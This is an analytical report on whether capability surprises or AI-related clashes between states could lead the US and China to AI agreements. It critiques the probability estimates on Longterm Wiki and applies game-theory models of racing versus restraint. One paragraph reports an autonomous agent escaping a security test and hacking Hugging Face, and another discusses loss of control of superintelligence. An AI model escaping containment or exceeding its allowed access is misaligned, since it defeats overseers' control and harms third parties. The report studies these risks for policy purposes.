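# Capability surprises and AI-related conflict between states as triggers for AI agreements: the probability estimates and their basis

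## The two triggers and the kinds of agreement they might produce

States sometimes make precautionary agreements, which are meant to reduce a danger before it causes great harm. Two commonly suggested triggers for such an agreement on AI between rivals such as the United States and China are an unexpected jump in what AI systems can do and an incident between states in which an AI system plays a part. Rough probability estimates are 10–20% for the first and 5–10% for the second.

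Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing which events count, how demanding the agreement has to be, and whether the percentage is the probability of the event alone or of the event and the agreement together.

### Capability surprises

A capability surprise is an advance in AI that informed governments or forecasters did not expect at that time. A recent example is Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point in the movement to restart talks between the American and Chinese governments. Nine days after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global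 Finance Elite* (2026) reported dread among policymakers in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Governments were already worried about such surprises. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that the institute's mission was "to minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances.

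Surprise depends on the observer, which makes the category hard to apply. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that an event changes someone's beliefs only if that person had not already predicted it. The public may be astonished by something that specialists have expected for a year. That is not a capability surprise under the definition used here, although public alarm may still affect what governments do next. A classified military system could be one if it shocked a handful of officials in a rival capital, even if the public heard nothing about it.

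For an agreement between rivals, the rival's own surprise matters most, and the two sides may draw different lessons from it. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked institute in Beijing, wrote that the "startling breakthrough moment" and the concentration of power in a few technology companies might intensify geopolitical competition. Li was plainly surprised, but a Chinese official who concluded only that competition might intensify would have a reason to spend more on AI and no particular reason to negotiate.

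Gradual progress is a harder borderline case. If models improve a little every month, no single release might surprise anyone, but the total change over two years may be far larger than forecasters predicted at the start. Whether that counts as a capability surprise depends on when the forecast used for comparison was made. Either way, gradual progress is probably a weak trigger, because there is no particular moment when governments would react.

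### Incidents between states

An AI-related international incident is a clash, attack, accident or near miss between states in which an AI system plays a material part. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, gives a hypothetical example in which autonomous weapons misidentify their targets and set off an international conflict. A less dramatic incident would be a state's spies using an AI agent to break into another state's computers.

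This definition depends heavily on what counts as a "material part". In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The first criterion is whether AI was a factor in what happened. An AI-assisted, state-sponsored espionage campaign clearly met it and was placed in the top category, "escalate". The criterion worked less well for harms that build up over many small interactions, where nobody can tell whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

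The probability can change a great deal depending on how strictly one reads the causal test. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* treats AI assistance in the next attack on critical infrastructure as virtually certain, because the relevant tools are already so widespread. If any use of AI is enough, almost every serious cyberattack by one state on another will soon qualify, but few will if the attack must have been impossible without AI. A sensible middle reading would count events that would have taken a clearly different course without the system. Investigators may need months to establish this, however, and by then governments will have reacted to whatever they believed in the first days.

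The most literal conflicts between states also tend to fall outside existing frameworks and proposals for handling AI incidents. In the exercise by Gomez and colleagues, the framework excluded a case of military AI targeting at the second criterion because it follows the exemptions in existing regulation. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It proposes that the two governments use the channel for shared risks, such as theft by criminals or loss of control, and handle clearly adversarial acts by a state elsewhere. A channel designed this way could therefore have no role after a deliberate attack by one of its members.

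A large AI accident need not involve any conflict between states. In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a security test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). Both companies are American. The main foreign element was a Chinese open model, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack after leading American models refused to process the data (Geo News, *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026). The accident therefore falls outside the 5–10% category. It might instead count as a capability surprise. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented, but Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told reporters that his firm's own agents already produced similar results.

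Many writers call an event of this kind a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid to decision-makers. The term can also cover events that fit neither trigger, such as a domestic accident, but it doesn't cover a capability surprise that officials regard purely as good news.

### A ladder of agreements

Agreements vary greatly in how much they require of a state. There are five kinds, listed here roughly from least to most demanding: talks, incident notification, bans on particular uses, mutual inspection, and limits on training.

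Talks require the least from governments. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, with neither side giving anything up in return for the other's restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a similar proposal called "AI safety in parallel", along with the judgement that mutually binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably not possible right now.

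Incident notification adds a procedure for one government to tell the other quickly when something goes wrong, through people who understand the technology. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel, with no enforceable commitments, to keep a malfunction from looking like an attack. The existing Defense Telephone Link between the U.S. and Chinese militaries is far too slow for that because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adding shared definitions, routine exchange of information and a joint review after each incident. Washington and Beijing have already agreed on paper to incident notification, with a 2026 agreement to set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents. However, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that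 President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

These two rungs are communication agreements, which don't limit anyone's AI development. Diplomats also speak of confidence-building measures, which are actions that reduce hostility and improve trust. Lawfare notes that these have come back into use while treaties and bans are politically difficult.

A ban on a particular use is the first restrictive agreement on the ladder, meaning the first that limits what the parties may build, train or deploy. States might, for instance, promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of such decisions. On MacCarthy and Schonander's account, their statement is closer to talks than to a ban, because neither government made its restraint depend on the other's and the two negotiated only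 the timing and setting of the announcement.

Mutual inspection is mainly useful for making limits believable, and it limits nothing by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. The drawback of inspection is that inspectors see things that states and companies want to keep secret.

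Limits on training are at the top. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines one such limit, a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. States would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions.

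Even this careful version raises the question of how a state can withdraw. Finke compared arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty, though states usually insist on a right to withdraw. He suggests four months' notice because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up and start building, and members should still be able to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could hold members to the cap after that country was ready to train. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation.

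That is a small penalty for a state that believes AI will decide its position in the world, and it explains why the estimate has to change from one rung to the next. The United States loses little by joining a voluntary reporting channel if China fails to report an incident, but it may lose its lead if it stays below an agreed training cap while China secretly trains a model above it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues for talking without signing anything because a partner can either leave a treaty openly or remain in it and cheat, and with AI each is hard to detect or carries little penalty. Supporters of a cap would reply that inspection can make cheating riskier. That may be right, but a training limit would then need the fourth rung as well as the fifth, and a crisis would have to win consent for both.

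Expectations therefore differ widely. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* contrasts former negotiators, who hope for a working group on one or two topics, with "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Someone who says a shock would "lead to an agreement" could mean either.

### From event to agreement

For a trigger to produce an agreement, three things have to happen. The event occurs, states read it as a danger they share, and they agree on something. The trigger probability is the chance of the first step within a stated period. The response probability is the chance that states reach an agreement, given that the event has happened, so it covers the second and third steps together. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability, the chance that the event happens and leads to an agreement:

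joint probability = trigger probability × response probability

If the chance of a capability surprise is 15%, the middle of the 10–20% range, and states would respond with an agreement 30% of the time, the joint probability is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%. The 30% is invented for illustration, but it could come from a 50% chance that states see a shared danger and a 60% chance that they then agree. This calculation applies only if the 10–20% range describes the surprise alone. If the range already includes the agreement, multiplying by 30% discounts for the response twice.

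The second step is easy to overlook. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot, and the event being likely to occur is only one of them. The event also has to come early enough, people have to connect it with AI, and it has to make them oppose further AI development rather than want more of it. The essay describes how this can fail in a conflict between states. If an adversary used AI to attack American infrastructure, people would probably be angry at the adversary and pay little attention to the technology. An incident can therefore be undeniably international and AI-related and still fail at the second step. The US and Chinese governments had not completed that step even in calmer conditions by September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers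 are", as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

Someone using the formula could easily add the figures for the two triggers as though they were separate risks, when a single cyberattack could be both an international incident and the first sign of an unexpected capability. They could also easily credit the event with an agreement that governments would have reached anyway. That second mistake matters most for talks and notification, which governments can arrange at an ordinary summit.

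### Why people plan around a crisis

Interest in triggers comes largely from pessimism about reaching agreement without one. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the present political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination "close to impossible". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. They say China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want rules for it. Regulators everywhere are outmatched. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

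They argue that a crisis could loosen this deadlock because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block them and makes the consequences of doing nothing visible. They support the claim with cases from nuclear safety, finance and computer security. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and attributes part of Beijing's scepticism about arms control to this.

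The deadlock argument is stronger for the upper rungs than for the lower ones. Wilkinson and colleagues allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, and the incident channel came about without a disaster on the scale they describe. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published four months after their paper, still found consensus on safety hard to reach but reported promising signs of talks.

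No one in this debate offers a crisis as a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and they urge governments to draft treaty frameworks in advance because the opportunity after a crisis will be short. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* goes further and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dismisses as a fantasy the idea that a large enough shock would make the world respond sensibly. Both of these pieces come from people who want AI development halted now and so have reason to discourage waiting. Their advice not to wait is still hard to fault, and for the more modest agreements it is easy to follow. Beijing did not answer the hotline after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or the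 collision of American and Chinese aircraft near Hainan in 2001, which is why Elmgren and Koh want officials to use an AI channel for routine business long before they need it in an emergency.

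## The published probability ranges and where they come from

The figures of 10–20% and 5–10% both come from one table in Longterm Wiki's *International Coordination*, a page of an online reference work on AI and the long-term future. Under the heading "Crisis Motivation Potential", the table gives three kinds of event that might push governments to cooperate:

| Event | What it might do | Probability |
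|---|---|---|
| Major AI incident | A catastrophe could set off emergency cooperation | 15–25% by 2030 |
| Capability surprise | An unexpected advance could motivate precaution | 10–20% |
| International incident | An AI-related conflict between states could drive agreements | 5–10% |

The row for a major AI incident is useful, although this report covers two other triggers, because it is the only row with a date and the only one whose estimate the page repeats in another table. No text around the table explains any of the numbers.

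### Who made the numbers

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, runs the site. He describes it as "written fully with LLMs" (large language models). He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a set of scripts, and adding a basic page costs about $3 to $6. He warns that a percentage without a citation "might well be a guess by Claude". This warning applies to the figures for capability surprises and international incidents, since neither has a citation.

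A language model trained on much of what people have published about AI diplomacy may well produce a number close to an informed person's off-the-cuff guess. That number would be a rough summary of existing opinion rather than new evidence. The site gives no reason to believe its numbers, and there is no record of what prompts Gooen's scripts used, how the model arrived at 10–20%, or how much the answer would change on a second attempt.

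Some of its percentages lead back to a real source. When a 36% figure about the Giving Pledge came up in an online discussion, Gooen traced it to a published report. The pledge is a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and the report found that of 22 American signatories who had died, eight (36%) had kept it. Gooen still recommended "being a bit paranoid" about specifics.

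Longterm Wiki has many errors that a human editor would probably have caught. The summary of its *International Coordination* page calls the page an empty placeholder, although several thousand words follow. *AI Structural Risk Cruxes*, a page on how AI might concentrate power, links to Wikipedia's engineering article on structural failure. *AI Safety Solution Cruxes* lists a dictionary entry for "crux" as its official website.

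The table's wording does not seem to appear anywhere outside the site, and there is no sign of an earlier version. The site exists under more than one name, so its pages can look like independent sources that agree. EA Crux Project's *Coordination Capacity*, a page from the same project, links to the *International Coordination* page and repeats its claim that a lack of coordination cuts investment in safety by 30–60%. Both pages attribute this claim to unnamed research.

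The table is probably also older than the most important recent events. The page describes China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance as past and India's AI summit as upcoming, which suggests that the text was generated in the second half of 2025. If so, the estimates predate the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face breach and the US–China agreement on an incident channel. Gooen's institute is moving into maintenance mode, so it may never update them.

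### What the table leaves out

Neither figure comes with a date, a source, a method or a resolution criterion (a rule for deciding whether a forecast came true).

The missing date alone can change the implied five-year probability tenfold. Suppose that a capability surprise has a 15% chance of happening and that the risk is the same every year. If the 15% covers five years, the yearly chance is about 3%. If it is a yearly figure, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. If it covers the 15 years to 2040, the chance in the first five is only about 5%. The "by 2030" in the row for major AI incidents probably applies to the whole column, and the calculations below assume so, but the table's author cannot be asked to confirm this.

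The table gives no resolution criteria, so nobody can tell whether the events have already happened. Mythos surprised governments in April 2026. If that was a capability surprise in the table's sense, the trigger has occurred and its probability is now 100%. The same is true of major AI incidents if the Hugging Face breach counts as one. For international incidents, a 5–10% chance of the event itself makes sense only under a strict definition of how large a part AI must play, and the table doesn't give one.

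In a separate table on shared recognition of risk, the page does attribute its range for major AI incidents, 15–25% by 2030, to "academic research", but it gives no author, title or link. Judging by their titles and the page's descriptions, none of the works on its reading list forecasts AI incidents. They cover proposals for an international AI agency, barriers to global governance, verification, US–China dialogue, AI summits and lessons from nuclear history. Unless someone can name the research, the 15–25% range is no better supported than the other two.

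The page also uses that range for both "near-miss incidents", in the table on shared risk, and a catastrophe, in the crisis table. Near misses are normally far more common than catastrophes, so the same range can hardly be right for both.

One survey avoids these problems. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate the likelihood and severity of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). MIT's public website for the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a catastrophic outcome means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The site also states that the estimates assume governments and companies carry on as usual. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10%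 chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030.

This survey is very unlikely to be the missing academic research, because Axios called it recent in July 2026 and it rates risks one by one instead of giving a single figure for a major incident. However, it suggests the wiki's range is low, since experts who put each of 18 catastrophes above 10% would presumably put the chance of at least one smaller but still "major" incident well above 25%.

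### The chance of an event, or of an event and an agreement?

The percentages in the crisis table could be the probability of each trigger alone or the joint probability of the trigger and an agreement. The best evidence that they cover the trigger alone is that the 15–25% range also appears in the table on shared risk, where it plainly refers to the chance of a major AI incident by 2030, with no mention of governments' reactions. The matching range and date suggest that the crisis table reuses this estimate, in which case the whole column presumably gives the probability of the triggers alone.

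The rest of the table suggests the other interpretation. Its heading is about motivation, and each row describes an event leading to cooperation, so someone reading across a row will naturally take the percentage to cover the whole sequence. They could then conclude that a capability surprise has a 10–20% chance of producing an agreement.

Another estimate loosely fits the joint reading. Longterm Wiki's *International AI Coordination Game Model*, which analyses the rivalry between the United States and China, puts the likelihood of "crisis escalation" between 2024 and 2030 at 20%. If that means a confrontation between states over AI, and a quarter to a half of such confrontations led to agreements, the result would be exactly 5–10%. But the page never defines crisis escalation, and the site has so many undefined percentages that some are bound to fit together by chance.

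The phrase "by 2030" suggests that the column does not give response probabilities (the chance that an event, if it happens, leads to an agreement), because those would not normally need a calendar date. The heading would still allow that reading, in which case international incidents would lead to agreements only 5–10% of the time.

On balance, the published ranges most likely give the probability that a trigger occurs. This interpretation is also the least useful for judging how probable an agreement is, because it leaves open how governments would respond.

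### Do the figures fit the rest of the site?

Other pages on the site estimate the chance of cooperation directly, which makes it possible to test each reading. Suppose first that the three ranges are joint probabilities to 2030 and that the three outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one event leads to an agreement is one minus the chance that none does. Using the midpoints of the ranges, 20%, 15% and 7.5%:

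1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.925) = 1 − 0.629 = 0.371

The result is 37% with the midpoint of every range, 27% with the low end, and 46% with the high end. The game model gives "crisis-driven cooperation" a 15% chance between 2025 and 2030, less than half the midpoint result.

Assuming independence may overstate the total, because one event could belong in two rows. Overlap lowers the total, but never below the largest single figure, which is 20% at the midpoints. The total falls to 15% only if the estimate for major AI incidents is at the bottom of its range and the other two outcomes never happen without such an incident. A defender of the joint reading could reply that the table counts any agreement, even a promise to hold talks, whereas the 15% scenario involves safety frameworks and slower AI development. That would remove the conflict, but it would also mean that the table couldn't be used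 to estimate the probability of restrictive agreements.

If the ranges are trigger probabilities, there is no contradiction, and the two pages together imply a response probability:

0.15 ÷ 0.371 ≈ 0.40

So governments would respond to a trigger with cooperation about 40% of the time, or between 33% and 55% using the ends of the ranges. Even this is probably too high as a reading of the site, because the 15% scenario also lists a breakthrough in Track 2 diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts and former officials), which doesn't require a crisis. In any case, the 40% figure is one unsupported number divided by another, so it is only the rate that someone who accepts both numbers would have to believe.

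*International Coordination*, a different page on the site, assigns 20–25% to "coordination consolidation", a scenario in which a major incident or a change of leadership brings the United States back into cooperation and a binding international framework emerges by 2030. The same division now yields a different response probability, between 0.54 and 0.67. Unless it leaves China out, a binding framework should be at least as hard to achieve as the cooperation in the 15% scenario, yet the site gives it a higher probability.

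The estimate for a coordinated pause is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Longterm Wiki's *Pause and Redirect* gives a 5–15% chance to a scenario in which the world deliberately halts the training of the most powerful AI systems. The scenario requires a "Goldilocks crisis", severe enough to force action but not to destroy civilisation. People would also have to be sure that AI had caused the crisis and see that worse could follow, and the crisis would have to come before AI became too entrenched to stop. The United States, China, the European Union and more than 150 other countries would then sign a treaty with inspections and criminal penalties.

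The midpoint estimates are 10% for this scenario and 20% for a major AI incident, which implies that half of all major incidents would end in a worldwide halt. If any of the three triggers could start the process, the share is 27%, which is still high for what the page describes as one of the least likely paths. The periods don't match exactly because the scenario runs until 2040, but its crisis and treaty both occur before 2030.

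The pause page supports its emphasis on a crisis by citing the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed and polls showed wide support, but no company paused. The page concludes that public support was not enough without a galvanising event. Support alone did fail, but no crisis occurred, so the episode is not evidence that one would have led to a pause.

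Longterm Wiki's page on structural risks also estimates the probability of US–China coordination in general, but the 15–50% in its summary is misleading. The body of the page gives 15–30% for meaningful coordination and 35–50% for narrow coordination on specific risks, such as accident hotlines. The summary combines the bottom of the first range with the top of the second. A third position, that rivalry rules out coordination altogether, gets 25–40%. If the three positions exclude each other, the chance of at least some coordination is 60–75%, which is higher than anything in the summary's range.

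It is unclear whether these ranges are probabilities of events. The same ranges for meaningful and narrow coordination appear on Longterm Wiki's solutions page, where the summary gives several neighbouring percentages as the share of people who hold a view. If 15–30% of experts believe that coordination is achievable, the chance of achieving it could be much higher or lower. The solutions page also separates the estimate by subject, with US–China cooperation at 60–70% for AI-enabled bioweapons, 50–60% for nuclear command systems and 30–40% for autonomous weapons. This breakdown is useful because the difficulty of an agreement depends heavily on what it covers, but these numbers have no source either.

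### The site's own diagram points toward racing

The game model includes a flow diagram showing what different events would lead to. It starts from mutual suspicion between the United States and China and branches into a crisis, a capability breakthrough or sustained dialogue.

Three paths lead to faster racing, with no branch toward an agreement: a US breakthrough that causes a panicked response in China, a Chinese breakthrough that leads the United States to accelerate, and a military close call that intensifies fears about security. Only two other paths can lead to an agreement. After a major AI incident, leaders may respond cooperatively or competitively, and a cooperative response creates an opportunity for a safety agreement. Successful unofficial dialogue can create the same opportunity if the two sides find a workable way to verify compliance.

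Taken literally, the diagram sets the response probability at zero for a breakthrough by either side and for a military near miss. These events closely resemble the two triggers that the crisis table presents as reasons for hope. A table further down Longterm Wiki's game page also lists a capability breakthrough among the causes of accelerating competition, a scenario with a 35% chance, so the diagram's zeros are not just a drawing error.

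The two pages can be partly reconciled. The diagram concerns a breakthrough by one side that frightens the other. A surprise that frightens both governments equally, such as the discovery that widely available models can break into banks, might work more like a major AI incident and leave leaders with a choice. The crisis table does not separate these two cases, although the chance of an agreement may depend more on which one occurs than on anything else.

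The difference between the two pages on military close calls is harder to explain away. The *Pause and Redirect* page suggests that military AI nearly starting a war could lead to a global treaty, whereas on the game page a close call only speeds up the race. Either outcome is possible, and the game page's text describes the effect of AI crises as unpredictable, but the diagram has no branch leading to cooperation.

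### The surveys and the Metaculus figure

Hardly any of the evidence behind the game page can be checked, although the page seems at first to be much better supported than the crisis table. It refers to research by well-known institutes in nearly every paragraph and attributes its risk estimates to surveys, published analysis and "expert elicitation", the practice of systematically asking specialists for their judgement. But it does not identify the experts or give any details of how many there were, what they were asked or when. The page's own data record no external links or footnotes, and its sources field is empty.

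According to the page, surveys by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, show disagreement among experts, with confidence intervals of 30–80% for important coordination scenarios. The page doesn't name the surveys or the scenarios. It also confuses the spread between experts' views with a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty around an estimate. A real survey report would keep the two separate.

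Another table on the page divides expert opinion into an optimistic 25%, a middle 50% and a pessimistic 25%. The optimists expect crises to build momentum for cooperation, the middle group expects mixed results that depend on timing and on who gets the blame, and the pessimists expect faster racing. The same split applies to the overall prospects for coordination and to whether verification is feasible. Experts would be unlikely to divide in identical proportions on three different questions, so the split looks like a template.

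The most specific claim is on the game page, which states that the combined forecasts of participants on the website Metaculus give a 60–70% probability to "continued deterioration of coordination prospects through 2030 absent major catalyzing events". The page does not identify a Metaculus question. Metaculus questions normally have written rules for deciding the answer, and "deterioration of coordination prospects" would need much more detail to serve as such a rule.

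Even if the forecast is real, it applies only to a world without a major catalysing event, so it has no bearing on the two triggers, which are such events. The remaining 30–40% is also not the chance that a catalyst would work. The page's summary makes the figure more misleading by dropping the condition and presenting 60–70% as the chance of deterioration in general.

The structural risks page has similar problems with its references. It attributes the percentages in its decision tree to expert elicitation, but then describes most of its estimates as subjective and says that many of its questions have no clear empirical test. The only research it lists for US–China coordination is a work on great-power competition by RAND, an American research institute, and the link goes to RAND's home page.

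There is no calculation to make up for the lack of sources. The to-do list in the game page's source file includes completing the sections on quantitative analysis, which still had eight placeholders, and limitations, which had six. The page includes a payoff matrix for the two countries, but makes an algebraic mistake in drawing its main conclusion from the matrix. Nothing connects the matrix to the 15% for crisis-driven cooperation.

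### What well-formed estimates would state

A usable estimate for either trigger needs separate probabilities for the event and for the response. A capability surprise could be counted as having occurred if, between January 2027 and December 2030, an AI system does something that a named panel of forecasters had given less than a 10% chance of happening by then, and senior officials in both Washington and Beijing publicly treat it as a security danger. The panel's forecast establishes that the advance was a surprise, and the reaction in both capitals excludes breakthroughs that alarm only one government.

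For an international incident, the forecaster would have to specify how much harm is enough and how large a part AI must play. The incident could be defined as a clash, attack or near miss between two states that kills someone, causes at least $100 million in damage or leads either side to raise its military alert level. Official or independent investigators would also have to conclude that the event would have gone clearly differently without the AI system. Such investigations take time, so the estimate needs separate deadlines for the event and the finding.

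The response needs to be defined just as carefully. A forecaster could ask whether the United States and China will announce a new agreement within 18 months of the event, with separate estimates for communication and restrictive agreements. It would also help to estimate the chance of the same agreement without any shock. If, hypothetically, the two governments had a 25% chance of signing a notification agreement without a crisis and a 40% chance after one, the crisis would add only 15 percentage points.

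Some published forecasts already come close to this standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a 50% chance that a major government restricts an AI release by 2030. This forecast specifies an actor, an action and a deadline, and the paper identifies the forecasters as experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

Forecasters should also show their reasoning, starting with the reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. The estimate depends heavily on this choice. Longterm Wiki's pause page cites Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, for 149 recorded AI incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, and concludes that none of the notable ones was the kind of crisis its scenario requires. A forecaster who started from all recorded AI incidents would therefore expect almost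 none to produce a treaty. Starting from the most dangerous nuclear crises of the Cold War would give a much higher figure, but one based on only a handful of cases.

A forecaster who gives a range such as 10–20% should explain whether it is the spread of several people's answers or one person's uncertainty. If three forecasters said 10%, 12% and 20%, reporting only the range would hide that their median was 12%.

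## Why a shock can move rival states toward restraint or toward racing

A shock makes an agreement more likely only if it changes what governments expect to gain from restraint or from racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show which changes matter. In the simplest model, two states each either cooperate by holding back their most dangerous AI development or defect by racing ahead.

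### A matrix without a threshold

Longterm Wiki's game page uses these payoffs, with the American payoff first in each cell and higher numbers better:

| | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US defects** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that one government assigns to the other's cooperating. Its expected payoffs are then:

cooperate: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1

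defect: 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2

The page is correct up to this point, but its conclusion that defection is the better choice only when p is below 50% is wrong. Defecting is worth exactly one point more than cooperating at every value of p. Even a government certain of the other's cooperation would defect, because it would get 5 points instead of 4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The page also cites Stanford research as showing that US–China relations fall short of the 50% threshold, but this matrix has no threshold.

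The mistake matters because it suggests the wrong remedy. If there were a threshold at 50%, building enough trust would lead both governments to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back, so a shock can produce restraint only by changing the payoffs.

Making a race look more dangerous may not change the payoffs enough to produce restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. They argue that a race would bring several independent risks of catastrophe, so they lower mutual racing from 2 to 1. A state whose rival races still does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. They then argue that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone, since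 rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and they lower racing alone from 4 to 3.

At that point, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense of "dominant", because racing now ties with restraint if the other side holds back and still beats it if the other side races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. A small extra benefit from cooperation would break the tie. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5, for example, restraint would be the better choice once p exceeded two-thirds. They think cooperation has such benefits, so their conclusion can hold, but the argument needs to include them.

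### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is not a prisoner's dilemma. They accept two premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They derive three dangers from these premises.

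The most immediate danger of racing is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the leading project before it was finished. It might hold off if it could steal the technology or thought it could win the race itself, but in either case the leader would lack the comfortable lead that was supposed to make racing safe. The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the state that built it, and its abilities would probably have to grow very quickly to give a decisive advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

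If these dangers are bad enough, winning the race alone is worse for each state than mutual restraint. The game is then a trust dilemma, in which each side will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other.

The paper's payoff table almost certainly has two numbers swapped. As printed, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0, which would make restraint the best choice in every case and leave no dilemma. With the numbers corrected, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth p + 1, where p is the probability that the other state also holds back. Restraint is then the better choice whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. That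 conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, and the values of 10 and 1 in their table are assumptions.

The main disagreement is over whether a government would rank lone victory below mutual restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety work to the minimum. The argument for the formula is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, and this omission produces the prisoner's dilemma. The formula may still describe how a government thinks. The third of Katzke and Futerman's dangers is especially easy for a government to discount, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to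 gain the power themselves.

Other critics reject the premise of a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection whose contributors disagree about much, the political scientist James Fearon argues in detail that advanced AI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming strike would need a great many things to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance, and the target could disperse its weapons, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less, which favours restraint. But the dangers that were supposed to push states toward restraint also shrink, because losing is less frightening.

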